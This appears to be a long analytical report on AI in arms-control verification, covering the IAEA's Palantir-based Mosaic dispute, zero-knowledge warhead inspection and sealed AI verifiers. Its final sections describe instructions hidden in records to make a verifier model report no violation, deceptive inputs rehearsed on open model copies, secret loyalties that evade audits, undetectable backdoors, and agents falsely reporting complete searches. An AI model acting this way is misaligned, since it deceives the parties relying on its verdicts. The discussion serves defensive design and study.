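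Mahley then said that inspections could expose trade secrets. A drug plant's capacity can reveal the size of its market, and the layout of its equipment can reveal why it is efficient. If a company hid these details from inspectors, a competitor or hostile government could call that suspicious, and the company could clear itself only by revealing them. The United States also had the most extensive biodefence programme of any country in the talks, and some of its projects, including the germ factory in Nevada, were still secret.

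Most other governments disagreed. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the negotiation had said the draft should be the basis for a final decision. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the talks collapsed after the US speech. They might have failed anyway, because some delegations wanted to remove the protection for company secrets or abolish separate export controls on biological technology.

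AI could address part of Mahley's objection. Software can read public information about tens of thousands of laboratories and could help inspectors choose sites by risk instead of nearly at random. But it would make false allegations a worse problem, because every innocent facility that the system flagged would have to reveal secrets to clear its name, as Mahley described. The United States has not said whether the AI system it proposed in 2025 would examine American laboratories.

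### Russia's refusal of New START inspections

A state can also stop accepting inspections it used to allow. American inspectors had been visiting Russian bases under New START for about nine years when the pandemic interrupted the visits in March 2020. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, complaining that Western sanctions prevented its own inspectors from travelling on equal terms.

President Putin gave a more serious reason in February 2023. He accused the West of helping Ukraine to attack Russian bomber bases with drones, and said it was therefore absurd to let Americans inspect such bases. Russia then suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process but promised to respect the numerical limits (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*).

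Russia refused inspections partly to put pressure on the United States over Ukraine. But it also had a real security concern, because the same inspections would reveal information about bomber bases that is more useful to an enemy during a war. Using satellites and AI would avoid the dispute over inspectors' travel, but Morić and Korda's plan would still require Russia to display its bombers and mobile launchers. Russia has had more reason to refuse since June 2025, when Ukrainian drones destroyed several bombers parked in the open.

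### An inspectorate that uses all available information

States could use a neutral inspectorate instead of inspecting each other. Coe and Vaynman think this could in principle remove the trade-off, if the inspectorate reported only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and that no intelligence service had penetrated it. Russia has questioned the impartiality of the IAEA's methods since before the current interest in AI.

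The IAEA used to plan inspections largely by fixed rules, so plants of the same type with the same amount of material got similar visits in every country. Under its "state-level concept", the agency now assesses each state as a whole. It draws on all the safeguards-relevant information it has, including satellite images, trade data, scientific papers and tips from other governments. It then concentrates on the routes by which that state could most plausibly make a bomb.

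Russia led a challenge to this approach from 2012. Its diplomats complained that member states had not properly approved it, that judgements about a whole country could be subjective, and that rival governments could feed the IAEA false intelligence. They wanted findings to rest on facts established by inspectors. The agency replied with explanatory reports in 2013 and 2014. It listed six factors it would consider, such as a state's technical capabilities and its record of cooperation, and promised not to go beyond its legal agreements. Most members accepted this.

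Russia's own secrets were hardly at stake, because the IAEA does not inspect nuclear-armed states in the same way. Russia's warning about false intelligence was still reasonable, given the earlier forged documents about Niger. But if the IAEA ignored outside information, it would go back to the system that missed Iraq's secret plants in the 1980s. A sensible compromise is to let any information prompt a question or a visit, but to base findings only on evidence that inspectors have checked. AI makes this distinction more important because it lets the agency search far more information of uncertain quality.

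### The dispute over Mosaic

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Critics soon claimed that software from Palantir, a US data-analysis company with early CIA funding, had driven the agency's findings.

The best public account of the software is Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel in Eye of Iran Storm as Deadline Looms for Trump* (2018), which cites IAEA documents and officials familiar with the programme. Palantir had spent years adapting its predictive-policing software for inspectors, and the result was at the core of Mosaic, the agency's new $50 million computer platform. The tool mapped links between people, places and nuclear material, and helped inspectors plan and justify unscheduled visits. Inspectors had made 60 such visits in Iran since 2016. The amount of information the tool could process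 had grown 30-fold in three years, to about 400 million items, including social media posts.

Bloomberg reported that Brazil, India and other non-aligned countries said the IAEA's "integrity and credibility" were at stake. Andreas Persbo, then head of VERTIC, warned that analysts who put a false assumption into the agency's software could convince themselves "that shadows are real". An IAEA spokesman said the agency worked in a secure environment and within its existing legal powers. The article gives no evidence that the software had produced a false finding.

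Later allegations go much further. In July 2025, the journalist Kit Klarenberg wrote that intelligence stolen by Israel had very probably corrupted the system and caused unjustified inspections. That October, PassBlue's *Palantir, Seemingly Everywhere All at Once* (2025) said Palantir had "apparently" played a role in the IAEA report that Israel and the United States used to justify their attacks. The following March, Byline Times (2026) stated as fact that Palantir had informed the assessments that led to the strikes.

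Some of this rests on an imprecise idea of what Mosaic is. Klarenberg himself quotes an IAEA document describing Mosaic as more than 20 software projects, including an electronic system for recording inspections. An inspector may therefore use Mosaic to file a report without Palantir's software making any predictions.

At a press briefing in New York on 29 October 2025, an Iranian journalist suggested to IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi that an agency report had led to the war. Grossi rejected this "vigorously" and said the report contained nothing fundamentally different from what the agency had been saying for years, according to the UN's record of the briefing (UNifeed, *UN / IAEA Grossi Presser*, 2025).

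The UN's published extracts leave out Grossi's answer about Palantir. Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), an AI-written summary of the briefing, quotes him as denying that the agency blindly follows "some mysterious AI platform". According to the summary, he said that AI helps filter scientific papers and other open information, while inspectors draw the conclusions. His exact wording is uncertain, but he made a similar point the next day, when he told the Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw that the agency could judge Iran's programme "because we have been inspecting".

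The published grounds for the findings support Grossi. The board's resolution cited Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. Inspectors had found uranium particles at some of them. According to UN News (2025), Grossi told the board that Iran had repeatedly either not answered or given answers that were not technically credible, and had tried to "sanitise the locations". The estimate of Iran's uranium stock did not depend on a prediction either. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of it, or 98%.

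The evidence shows that Palantir's software helped plan inspections, but not that it produced the 2025 findings. The software may have influenced which places the inspectors visited, and Grossi's answers do not rule this out. The agency could reduce suspicion by recording what prompted each unscheduled visit, letting auditors from several countries read the records, and publishing how many visits prompted by software found nothing.

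Iran stopped cooperating with the IAEA in July 2025 after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, a much bigger grievance than any software. In a February 2026 letter, it told the agency that normal inspections would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". Satellite images had just shown regular traffic near a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The agency asked to inspect the complex, and Iran replied that the site had been attacked. By September 2026 the IAEA had been unable to verify Iran's programme for more than a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*, although it had inspected the Bushehr power plant in June.

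### Accusations that nobody can explain

An accused state will ask for the evidence. In 2008 the IAEA questioned Iran about documents that appeared to describe work on a nuclear warhead. Foreign governments had supplied many of them and did not allow the agency to give Iran copies. Iran called the documents forgeries, and outsiders could not easily judge who was right.

AI could make such disputes worse, because a large model's score comes from billions of calculations that no diplomat can check. A language model can write out an explanation for its answer, but the explanation may be plausible without matching how the model produced the answer.

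Often nobody needs to explain how the model reached its result, because the evidence can be checked directly. If software points to a new building in a satellite picture, the accused state can look at the same picture. The test-ban monitoring network gives all signatories its data as well as its list of events, so they can do their own analysis. After the 1997 tremor near Novaya Zemlya, seismologists outside government could use recordings to show that it had happened under the sea, regardless of how the first alarm had arisen.

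The difficulty comes when the system has combined hundreds of clues that each mean little, so the score itself is the evidence. Analysts can then remove one source at a time and run the system again. If a laboratory's estimated chance of belonging to a weapons programme falls from 60% to 15% without one defector's report, the case rests mainly on that report. When several reports repeat the same story, analysts should remove them all at once, or the case may look stronger than it is.

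Explaining why an AI system flagged a site shows a guilty state what to hide next time, and may expose a spy. An innocent state may be unable to use the explanation to clear itself. If the system flagged a military laboratory because its fermenters were too large, the laboratory might be making vaccine to stockpile secretly for soldiers, which the government would be unwilling to reveal.

An AI system's score alone should never justify an accusation. The inspecting party would also need the system's measured error rates and evidence that people outside the system could examine. This rule would let some real violations go unpunished, especially in biology, where decisive evidence is rare. Without the rule, other governments would have to take the accuser's word, and few would support sanctions on that basis.

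### Dependence on a supplier

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis. A verification system that relied on these models would have lost them for 19 days, long enough for a state to load many missiles into silos.

The order had nothing to do with arms control, but a government could use the same power during a treaty dispute. Relying on another country's satellite images carries a similar risk. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images it had been sharing through a government service.

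An inspectorate can protect itself by keeping a copy of the model on its own computers. The small models that the IAEA's workshop favoured would make this fairly cheap, and Euratom's camera software already comes from the European Commission's own research centre. Keeping a fixed copy also avoids supplier updates that can suddenly change the model's measured error rates. The inspectorate would still need chips, repairs and eventually a better model. It would also have to check the copy for behaviour its makers had hidden.

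States may distrust an AI supplier even if it never withdraws its software. In 2018 diplomats told Bloomberg they were concerned about Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel's close ties to President Trump. Byline Times objects that Palantir also provides targeting software for military operations against Iran, where it had helped plan inspections. Even if Palantir kept the two jobs entirely separate, Iran could not confirm it.

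The American offer on biological weapons has the same problem. Exporting American AI, as Fluegel suggests, might keep Washington involved, but it would also give other members a reason to object. Russia and China are unlikely to let an American system assess their laboratories, and the United States would hardly accept a Chinese one. The countries could run two systems side by side and investigate whenever either raised an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms.

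### Consent, shared data and a right of reply

Much of the distrust comes from rules that change without the inspected state's agreement. States could agree in advance which sources the AI may use, who keeps the data and for how long, and which version of the model inspectors should use. Daley would also let the inspected state check what inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. Prior agreement would have met Russia's complaint that IAEA members had not approved the state-level concept, but it would not limit what a rival's intelligence service could infer from other sources.

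States can also easily withdraw their consent. On 9 September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections after the bombing. Iran declared the agreement terminated ten weeks later, the same day the agency's board passed another resolution on the Iranian nuclear programme.

Sharing all the data works well for seismic monitoring because the recordings reveal few secrets. Sharing also lets smaller countries check a finding without their own satellites or spies. In a biodefence laboratory, the data are often secret, so sharing them would raise Mahley's objection again. An information barrier might avoid this, but both sides would have to trust the device.

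A right of reply would help most with honest mistakes, such as a weather-balloon trailer that looks like a biological weapons plant. It would do little to reassure a government that believes its rival wants to attack regardless of the reply. A clearer explanation of why an algorithm had chosen a site would not have reassured Saddam Hussein, who feared being overthrown, or Iran, which had already been bombed.

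Such fears can fade for political reasons. In the mid-1980s Soviet leaders came to think that their military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and they accepted inspections they had earlier refused. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leadership, can make adversaries willing to risk intensive verification. Engineers can prepare verification methods before such a change occurs. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to monitor a nuclear test ban, and governments later included its ideas in the 1996 treaty.

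## Could an AI inspect secrets and report only its verdict?

No state has ever proved to another, under an arms control agreement, that it was dismantling real nuclear warheads. One reason is that a measurement good enough to identify a warhead also reveals how it is built. Physicists have therefore developed instruments that check an object and show only whether it passed. Several work in the laboratory on simple test objects. Since 2025, computer scientists have proposed something similar for documents. An AI would analyse both sides' secrets in a sealed computer, return an agreed answer and keep nothing. Researchers have built a small version, but they tested it on public texts, and it depends on chips that a rival state would have little reason to trust.

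### Why neither side trusts the other's device

An information barrier compares its secret measurement with an agreed standard and turns on a green or red light. The standard can be a list of attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. But the attributes have to describe real warheads, so the list may itself be secret, according to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017).

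The alternative is a template, a measurement of one warhead that the inspectors already believe is real. Engel and Danagoulian's *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes how inspectors could arrive unannounced at a missile base and pick a deployed warhead at random, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies. This step requires access to the base, which Russia has refused inspectors since 2022.

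The barrier requires both sides to trust the device. The inspected state fears that a device built by the inspectors will secretly record the measurement, while the inspectors fear that one built by the inspected state will show green whatever it measures. Letting both sides examine the device does not resolve these fears, because a modern chip has millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small for ordinary X-ray imaging. Some researchers have suggested using computers from the 1980s, whose chips have larger components, but someone still has to check their software.

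In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) built a circuit without digital electronics. It uses about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and single transistors, each large enough to X-ray or cut open. Only 15 of them carry the raw signal from the detector.

The team fired pulses of neutrons through a target and counted those that arrived about 56 microseconds later, because uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons of that energy. They divided this count by the count in a later window, where uranium has no such effect, so that a cheat could not imitate uranium-235 with a material that blocks neutrons of every energy. The ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations. In a real inspection, a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness would also sit in the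 beam, so the inspectors could compare two objects' ratios without working out what either object contained.

The targets were flat plates, much simpler than a warhead, and the team has not yet tested plutonium or a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. The neutron source was unsteady, so the main result uses data from only two stable days. The two sides would still have to check the detector, cables and power supply.

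Kowitt and colleagues suggest using random selection to guard against rigged equipment. For example, the inspectors could supply ten copies of the device, and the inspected state would take eight apart at random and keep two for the inspection. If the inspectors had rigged two copies, the chance that both would be kept is 1 in 45, or about 2%, which the researchers give as the limit on undetected tampering. But a single rigged copy would end up in the inspection 20% of the time. The 2% limit therefore applies only if one rigged copy is useless without the other, and a hidden recorder would work alone.

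### A measurement that contains no secret

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to inspect warheads in which the measurement itself would reveal no secrets. Their paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, adapts the zero-knowledge proof, a method from cryptography for showing that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

The inspectors want to know whether a warhead is identical to the template warhead. Sending neutrons through both and comparing the pictures would reveal the design. So before the inspection, the inspected state privately exposes each detector to neutrons, preloading it with the negative of the picture a genuine warhead would make. Suppose 3,000 neutrons would register at one point behind a genuine warhead. The state preloads that point with 2,000 counts, so it reads 5,000 after the inspection. At a thicker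 part of the warhead, where only 1,200 would register, the state preloads 3,800, and that point also reads 5,000. The picture is uniformly grey, as if nothing had stood in front of the detector.

If someone has altered the object so that 3,400 neutrons register at the first point, the total there reads 5,400 instead of 5,000. Neutron counts vary randomly by about the square root of their average, here about 71, so an excess of 400 is more than five times the normal variation.

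The random variation must not reveal anything either. If the state could preload exactly 2,000 counts every time, only the 3,000 from the warhead would vary, and the readings would scatter by about 55 instead of 71. An inspector who saw enough readings could calculate the 3,000 from the scatter. The preload therefore has to vary randomly too, so that the total scatters by about 71 however the 5,000 is divided between preload and warhead.

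A cheating state could give a detector a preload of 1,600 to suit its fake. To prevent this, the inspectors randomly choose which detector goes behind which object, and one of the objects is the template warhead.

| Object | Detector prepared for | Preload | Counts through the object | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Genuine | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Fake | Genuine | 2,000 | 3,400 | 5,400 |
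| Fake | Fake | 1,600 | 3,400 | 5,000 |
| Genuine | Fake | 1,600 | 3,000 | 4,600 |

If a state presents one template warhead and one fake, it has an even chance that the inspectors will put the detectors where it wants them. If they swap the detectors, both readings will be wrong. Over ten rounds with fresh detectors, the state would have about one chance in a thousand of going undetected.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, worked out a case with ten objects, where the test overlooks a mismatch 10% of the time. The cheat's best plan is to present nine fakes with nine matching detectors. The inspectors pair them all correctly by luck one time in ten, and otherwise the test may still miss the mismatch:

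P(cheat escapes) = 1/10 + 9/10 × 0.1 = 19%

Repeating the whole test once reduces this to under 4%. If a state tries to cheat and fails, the readings of 5,400 and 4,600 also show the inspectors how the fake differs from the real warhead. The secret is safe only if the state follows the protocol. This discourages cheating, but an honest state could also expose something by preparing a detector badly.

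### From metal cubes to neural networks

Philippe and colleagues tested the idea with detectors that contain no electronics. Each is a tube of gel with tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so neither side can hide a recorder inside. A covered pattern of steel and aluminium cubes stood in for the warhead. With seven detectors and about 1,200 bubbles in each, the team could confirm a matching pattern and recognise ones that differed significantly. They used one neutron energy and viewed the cubes from one side, but inspectors would have to choose among many angles to catch a careful fake.

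Other groups hide the design by different physical means. Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues proposed another interactive proof in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*. Engel and Danagoulian then demonstrated a simpler system with a hidden filter and a single-pixel detector, so it never forms an image. Kowitt's uranium foil comes from that work.

Template methods can confirm only warheads of the same design as the template. In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (2025), Lyu, Lyu and colleagues at the China Institute of Atomic Energy propose removing this limit with a neural network. They trained it on simulated measurements to recognise, without a template, whether the result of a zero-knowledge inspection came from a real warhead. Inspectors would no longer need to visit a missile base. But the network was trained to recognise real warheads from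 its makers' simulations, and no country would give a rival the designs needed to check those simulations. A network is also much harder to examine than a count of bubbles. For a yes-or-no comparison of two objects, the simpler method seems better.

### An AI in a sealed computer

To learn why a laboratory bought a fermenter, someone has to read purchase records, staff lists and perhaps a spy's report, because neutron measurements cannot show this. Neither side would show the other such documents. Cryptographic methods already let two parties compute a joint answer without revealing their private data. For example, two people can learn which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth. But these methods need an exactly defined calculation, and they are extremely slow for language models. One such system took about five minutes to produce each word fragment with a fairly small model,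 so an analysis of 1,000 fragments would take about three and a half days.

In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, all from Google and Google DeepMind, propose using an AI model as a trusted third party instead. The parties would agree beforehand on the model, its instructions, the kinds of data it may receive and the answers it may give. The computer would have to keep nothing from one case to the next. In one of their examples, a regulator checks whether a company stores customers' data unsafely. The model examines the company's code and databases and can output only "YES" or "NO".

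In an arms control version, the inspected state might load the records of a military laboratory onto a computer, and the inspecting party would load its intelligence about the same place. A model would then answer a question both sides had agreed on, which is whether the two sets of evidence contradict each other on a point that matters to the treaty. A small separate program would block any answer other than "yes", "no" or "cannot tell", and the operators would then wipe the computer, so that neither side sees the other's evidence.

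The sealed computer would probably be a trusted execution environment, a part of a chip that encrypts its memory and keeps other software out. It can also show outsiders which program it is running, using a digital signature like those on the test-ban stations' data. The manufacturer builds the secret signing key into the chip.

Stephenson and colleagues' *NDAI Agreements* (2025) analyses what such a computer would change in business. An inventor has to describe an idea to an investor to sell it, but risks losing it by doing so. If AI agents negotiate for both of them in sealed hardware, the inventor can reveal everything because the investor learns only the final terms. If the talks fail, the program releases no transcript and deletes its records, as *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes.

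The comparison between an inventor and a state works only if the state is honest. An inventor with a good idea gains by showing it, and so does a state that is complying and wants to prove it. A state with a secret weapons programme gains nothing by submitting the evidence, however well the computer protects it. Deleting the records is also a problem, because an accused state will ask to see the evidence, whereas a company can walk away from a failed deal. A verdict against a state should therefore lead only to a visit or another ordinary check.

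In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) describe what they call the first working system of this kind. They ran three small open models on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, a chip made for AI. The models answered questions about private documents, found what several private lists had in common and searched a private database. The documents were public texts in which the researchers had marked certain names and other details as secret.

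The models still revealed secrets in their answers when the hardware was sealed. Under hostile questioning, roughly half to all of the answers contained details marked as secret, depending on the model and the task. The researchers then trained the models to resist such questions and added another model to check each answer and rewrite it if necessary. Leaks fell to 5% or less, and in most tests the answers stayed about as accurate as before.

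Even a low leak rate adds up when a rival can keep asking. If each hostile question has a 1% chance of drawing out a secret, 100 questions have a 63% chance of drawing out at least one. The true rate may also be higher than the measured rate, since Duddu and He used the same type of model to catch paraphrased leaks and to count them, and the count could have missed the same paraphrases as the checker. They also told the system which details were secret. A military laboratory might not know which harmless-looking records would reveal something important when combined.

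Trask and colleagues' *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) offers a way to think about such systems as a whole. Structured transparency means letting others use information only for one agreed purpose. This requires keeping the inputs private, limiting what the output reveals, checking that both are genuine, and deciding who may change the rules. The paper describes the available tools as "not complete solutions in and of themselves". The sealed computer, for example, mainly protects the inputs, so the parties must meet the remaining requirements by other means.

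### How much a verdict reveals

Limiting the answers gives a firm ceiling on what leaks through them, even if the model misbehaves:

most information revealed = number of verdicts × log₂(number of possible answers)

A yes-or-no verdict reveals at most one bit, so 1,000 of them reveal at most 1,000 bits, about enough to store 125 letters of plain computer text. Allowing "cannot tell" as a third answer raises the maximum to about 1,585 bits. A written report can reveal more. The information theorist Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per character, so a 500-word report of about 3,000 characters could reveal as much as 3,000 yes-or-no verdicts.

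Routine yes-or-no verdicts reveal much less than the maximum of one bit each because the answer is usually predictable. If 1% of verdicts report a violation, each reveals about 0.08 bits on average, so 1,000 verdicts reveal about 80 bits.

A few yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if the inspecting party chooses the questions well. Suppose a mobile missile launcher is in one of 1,024 garages. An inspecting party that could ask "Is it in the first 512?" and then keep halving the list would find it with ten questions. Both sides should therefore agree on the questions before either loads any data, and limit how often anyone can ask them. They should also refuse questions whose answers have military value whether or not the state is complying.

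Covering several sites with one verdict reduces leakage further. A single verdict on whether all 50 of a state's laboratories comply with the treaty reveals one bit, while separate verdicts could reveal 50. But a bad verdict would not show which laboratory to visit. The inspecting party could accept this if the treaty then let it choose a few sites at random or run a second, narrower check.

The verdict also informs the inspected state. If a state has hidden two fermenters and the system reports no contradiction, the state learns that the other side's spies have probably missed them. A cheating government would highly value even this single bit of information. The inspecting party could leave its best intelligence out of the system, but that would make the verdict less useful.

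The ceiling covers only the agreed answers. A computer can also leak information through how long it takes to reply, how much power it draws or the faint radio signals it emits. Duddu and He pad every reply to the same length, so the time it takes doesn't depend on the answer. They also have the program go through every record in the database for each search, because an outsider who saw which ones it opened could guess what it had found. This makes searches much slower, and they consider it impractical beyond about 100,000 records.

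### Chips that neither side can inspect

Duddu and He assume that all parties trust the chips' manufacturers, and they don't test attacks that exploit power use and similar signals. Those choices may be reasonable for two banks, but they are not for the United States and Russia or China, because Intel and Nvidia are American companies. Anyone who obtained a manufacturer's signing key could make a rigged computer look genuine, and Russia or China would have to assume that the United States might do so.

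Shumailov and colleagues also write that the H100 and its successor, the H200, cannot by themselves keep data in their memory confidential or guarantee that nothing remains afterwards, so operators have to isolate the machine and switch it off and on between cases. They imagine a better machine with the model built permanently into a chip, which the parties would X-ray and compare with its blueprints. But Kowitt and colleagues say inspectors cannot do that check on today's digital chips. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so sealed AI has the same problem as earlier information barriers, on a much larger scale. Using chips from the 1980s would not solve it, because they could not run a useful language model.

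Two states could rely on physical isolation instead of trusting the chip. Each could bring its own computer, running the same open model, to a shielded room that both sides guard. Both computers would receive the same evidence, and their only connections to the outside would be wires to lamps, one for each possible answer. The circuit that controls the lamps could be as simple as Kowitt's, with parts that anyone can examine. Technicians would then destroy the computers while both sides watched, and the chips would cost very little compared with a missile.

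This would limit the damage that a rigged computer could do. If one side programmed its machine to answer "no violation" every time, the machines would disagree and the parties would fall back on an ordinary inspection. A machine that tried to leak a secret through the lamp could send only one bit per session. Either side could still block a verdict by making its machine disagree, and engineers would have to make sure that honest machines agreed, since different chips round numbers differently, which can change a model's answer. The room would also have to prevent leaks through radio signals, sound and variations in the power supply. Governments already build rooms like this for their own secrets, but they don't usually build them with a rival.

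### Genuine records

Even a perfectly secure computer will give the wrong verdict if a state loads false records. Warhead inspectors can partly address this by taking the template from a deployed missile. There is no equivalent check for documents, and a state with a secret programme may keep a second set of records.

The parties can use commitments to make false records harder to keep. Each evening the laboratory would compute a short code, called a hash, from that day's records and send it to the inspecting party. The hash reveals nothing useful about the records if the laboratory mixes in random data, but changing even one number later would produce a different hash. When the laboratory loads its records into the sealed computer, they have to match the hashes. A state could still falsify its records from the start, but it would have to do so for years without knowing what the other side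 would later find out. Inspectors could also choose a few freezers or storerooms at random and compare their contents with the records.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a working prototype, run in simulation, that uses cryptographic commitments to track warheads. It adds zero-knowledge proofs, so a state can show that its hidden records obey the treaty without revealing sensitive details. The method can show that the records are consistent, but the proof would not cover a warhead that was never recorded.

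The inspecting party can also supply false evidence. It might load a forged document like the ones about uranium from Niger, and the accused state would have no chance to point out the mistakes. The inspecting party should at least have to commit to its evidence as well, so that investigators could examine it later if a visit found nothing.

A dishonest state could also write its records to mislead the model. It might hide an instruction in a maintenance log telling the model to report no violation, or describe a weapons experiment in words that the model tends to read as vaccine work. This is easier because both sides must be able to examine the model before they accept it, so both will have a copy. Shumailov and colleagues warn that open models let an attacker prepare deceptive inputs in advance. If one false version in a thousand fooled the model, a state that tried 10,000 versions on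 its own copy would find about ten that worked.

The parties could make rehearsal less useful by approving several different models and picking one at random after everyone has committed to their evidence. A false record would then have to pass all of them to be safe from detection. Ordinary software could handle the parts of the task that need exact answers, such as adding up deliveries. When Shumailov's team had a small Google model check solutions to a simple colouring puzzle, the model was right only 35% of the time. It was more often able to write a correct program to do the checking. Today's models are far better, but a short program is still easier for two rivals to agree on.

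### Break-ins and broken codes

AI has also become much better at breaking into computers. On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest test network, without human help, in every run they completed. The institute had reviewed the network's design for security and not planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model failed every time. The fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

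The test favoured the attackers because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The network also imitated an ordinary company's, whereas a sealed computer would have no outside connection. The result still weakens the case for any version of the proposal that runs in a commercial data centre and receives evidence over the internet. Even an isolated computer needs software written on a connected one. A state with strong AI could attack the software while it was being written, or tamper with the records before they arrived. The parties should freeze the software early, let both sides search it for flaws with their own best models, and carry it to the room by hand.

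Isolating the machine also limits what the model could do if it tried to hack the system, a risk that depends on whether the model can be trusted.

Four days after the institute's report, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. These flaws are mathematical, so better programming will not fix them. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027.

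They did not publish their methods or name the affected algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether today's sealed chips use any of those algorithms for signatures or encryption. Newer algorithms can also have weaknesses. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no working system was affected.

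If someone learns to forge signatures, the parties can no longer trust new verdicts, but they can replace the signature scheme and carry on. Breaking the encryption would expose old secrets as well. A rival could record a laboratory's encrypted files on their way to the sealed computer this year and decrypt them in 2040, when some of the information might still matter, and warhead designs stay secret for even longer.

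The parties can reduce both risks by not relying on a single algorithm. The warhead-tracking prototype combines hash functions so that the two sides do not have to trust the same one, and its developers built a version of GOST, a Russian standard, for this purpose. For the most sensitive evidence, a locked case carried by hand is safer than any encrypted connection, because it gives a rival no encrypted data to store. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's protocol avoids the problem for warheads because the inspectors never receive a picture of the design, even an encrypted one.

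## What would have to be shown about the AI before rivals could rely on it?

A sealed computer can show both sides which AI model it is running, but not whether the model is trustworthy. How much rivals would need to know about the model depends on its job. Joint training and careful testing could probably provide enough assurance today for a small classifier that flags pictures for people to check. Nobody can yet provide enough assurance for a general model that analyses secret evidence by itself and reports only a verdict, because tests cannot rule out hidden behaviour and even the best models sometimes cheat.

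### Four ways a model can go wrong

A verifier AI could give a wrong answer because of an ordinary error, a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers), loyalty to its builder, or goals of its own. Some of these faults cannot occur in a narrow classifier.

| Fault | Example | Narrow classifier | General model acting as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | The model mistakes a snow-covered bomber for a shed | Yes | Yes |
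| Backdoor | The model overlooks any bomber with a certain pattern on its wing | Yes | Yes |
| Loyalty to the builder | The model interprets ambiguous evidence in its builder's favour | Only as a fixed bias | Yes |
| Goals of its own | The model conceals a failed search so that its work looks complete | No | Yes |

A narrow classifier turns a picture into a score. It has no information about who would benefit from a wrong score and no way to act on the world, so it cannot plan to deceive anyone. Its builder can still bias it, for example by labelling some of the builder's own bombers as transport planes in the training pictures. Testers can look for this by comparing the error rates for each country's aircraft.

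A general model can favour its builder more flexibly than a simple backdoor allows, because a backdoor of that kind has a fixed trigger. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) defines a secret loyalty as one that makes a model covertly advance a particular actor's interests while appearing to work normally. A model loyal to its builder could recognise many situations that matter to the builder and respond differently to each. For instance, it might accept a weak excuse for a suspicious purchase whenever the buyer was the builder's ally. The researchers trained models to have limited loyalties of this kind and found that the models could escape audits that rely only on questioning them.

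*AI Integrity* (2026) similarly distinguishes between systematic bias, basic backdoors and secret loyalties. Its example of a backdoor is a military drone that works normally until it detects a certain visual marker, then malfunctions or fails to engage its target. In verification, a state could paint such a marker on a hangar roof.

A model's own goals become a concern when it works as an agent, carrying out a long task with access to files and programs. Developers often train agents by rewarding good results, and an agent may learn to make its results look good instead of doing the work. An agent searching customs records could skip the hardest ones and report a complete search, even if it had no intention of helping a cheating state.

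### Backdoors that efficient tests cannot find

Backdoors are a particular problem between rivals because the builder has a strong motive to hide them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a builder can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

Their first method works on any classifier. Suppose a model screens scanned export documents. Each scan contains many tiny variations in shade that no reader would notice. The builder adds a hidden check that makes the model pass any document in which these variations encode a valid digital signature. Because the builder has the secret key, they can get any document through by altering it slightly. A tester who can only submit documents and see the answers would have to forge a signature to find even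 one document on which the altered model differs from the original. Examples of altered documents would not help the tester make a new one.

The second method hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The builder uses the agreed data and training program, and tampers only with the random numbers the program starts from. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this stronger result for two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer of random units.

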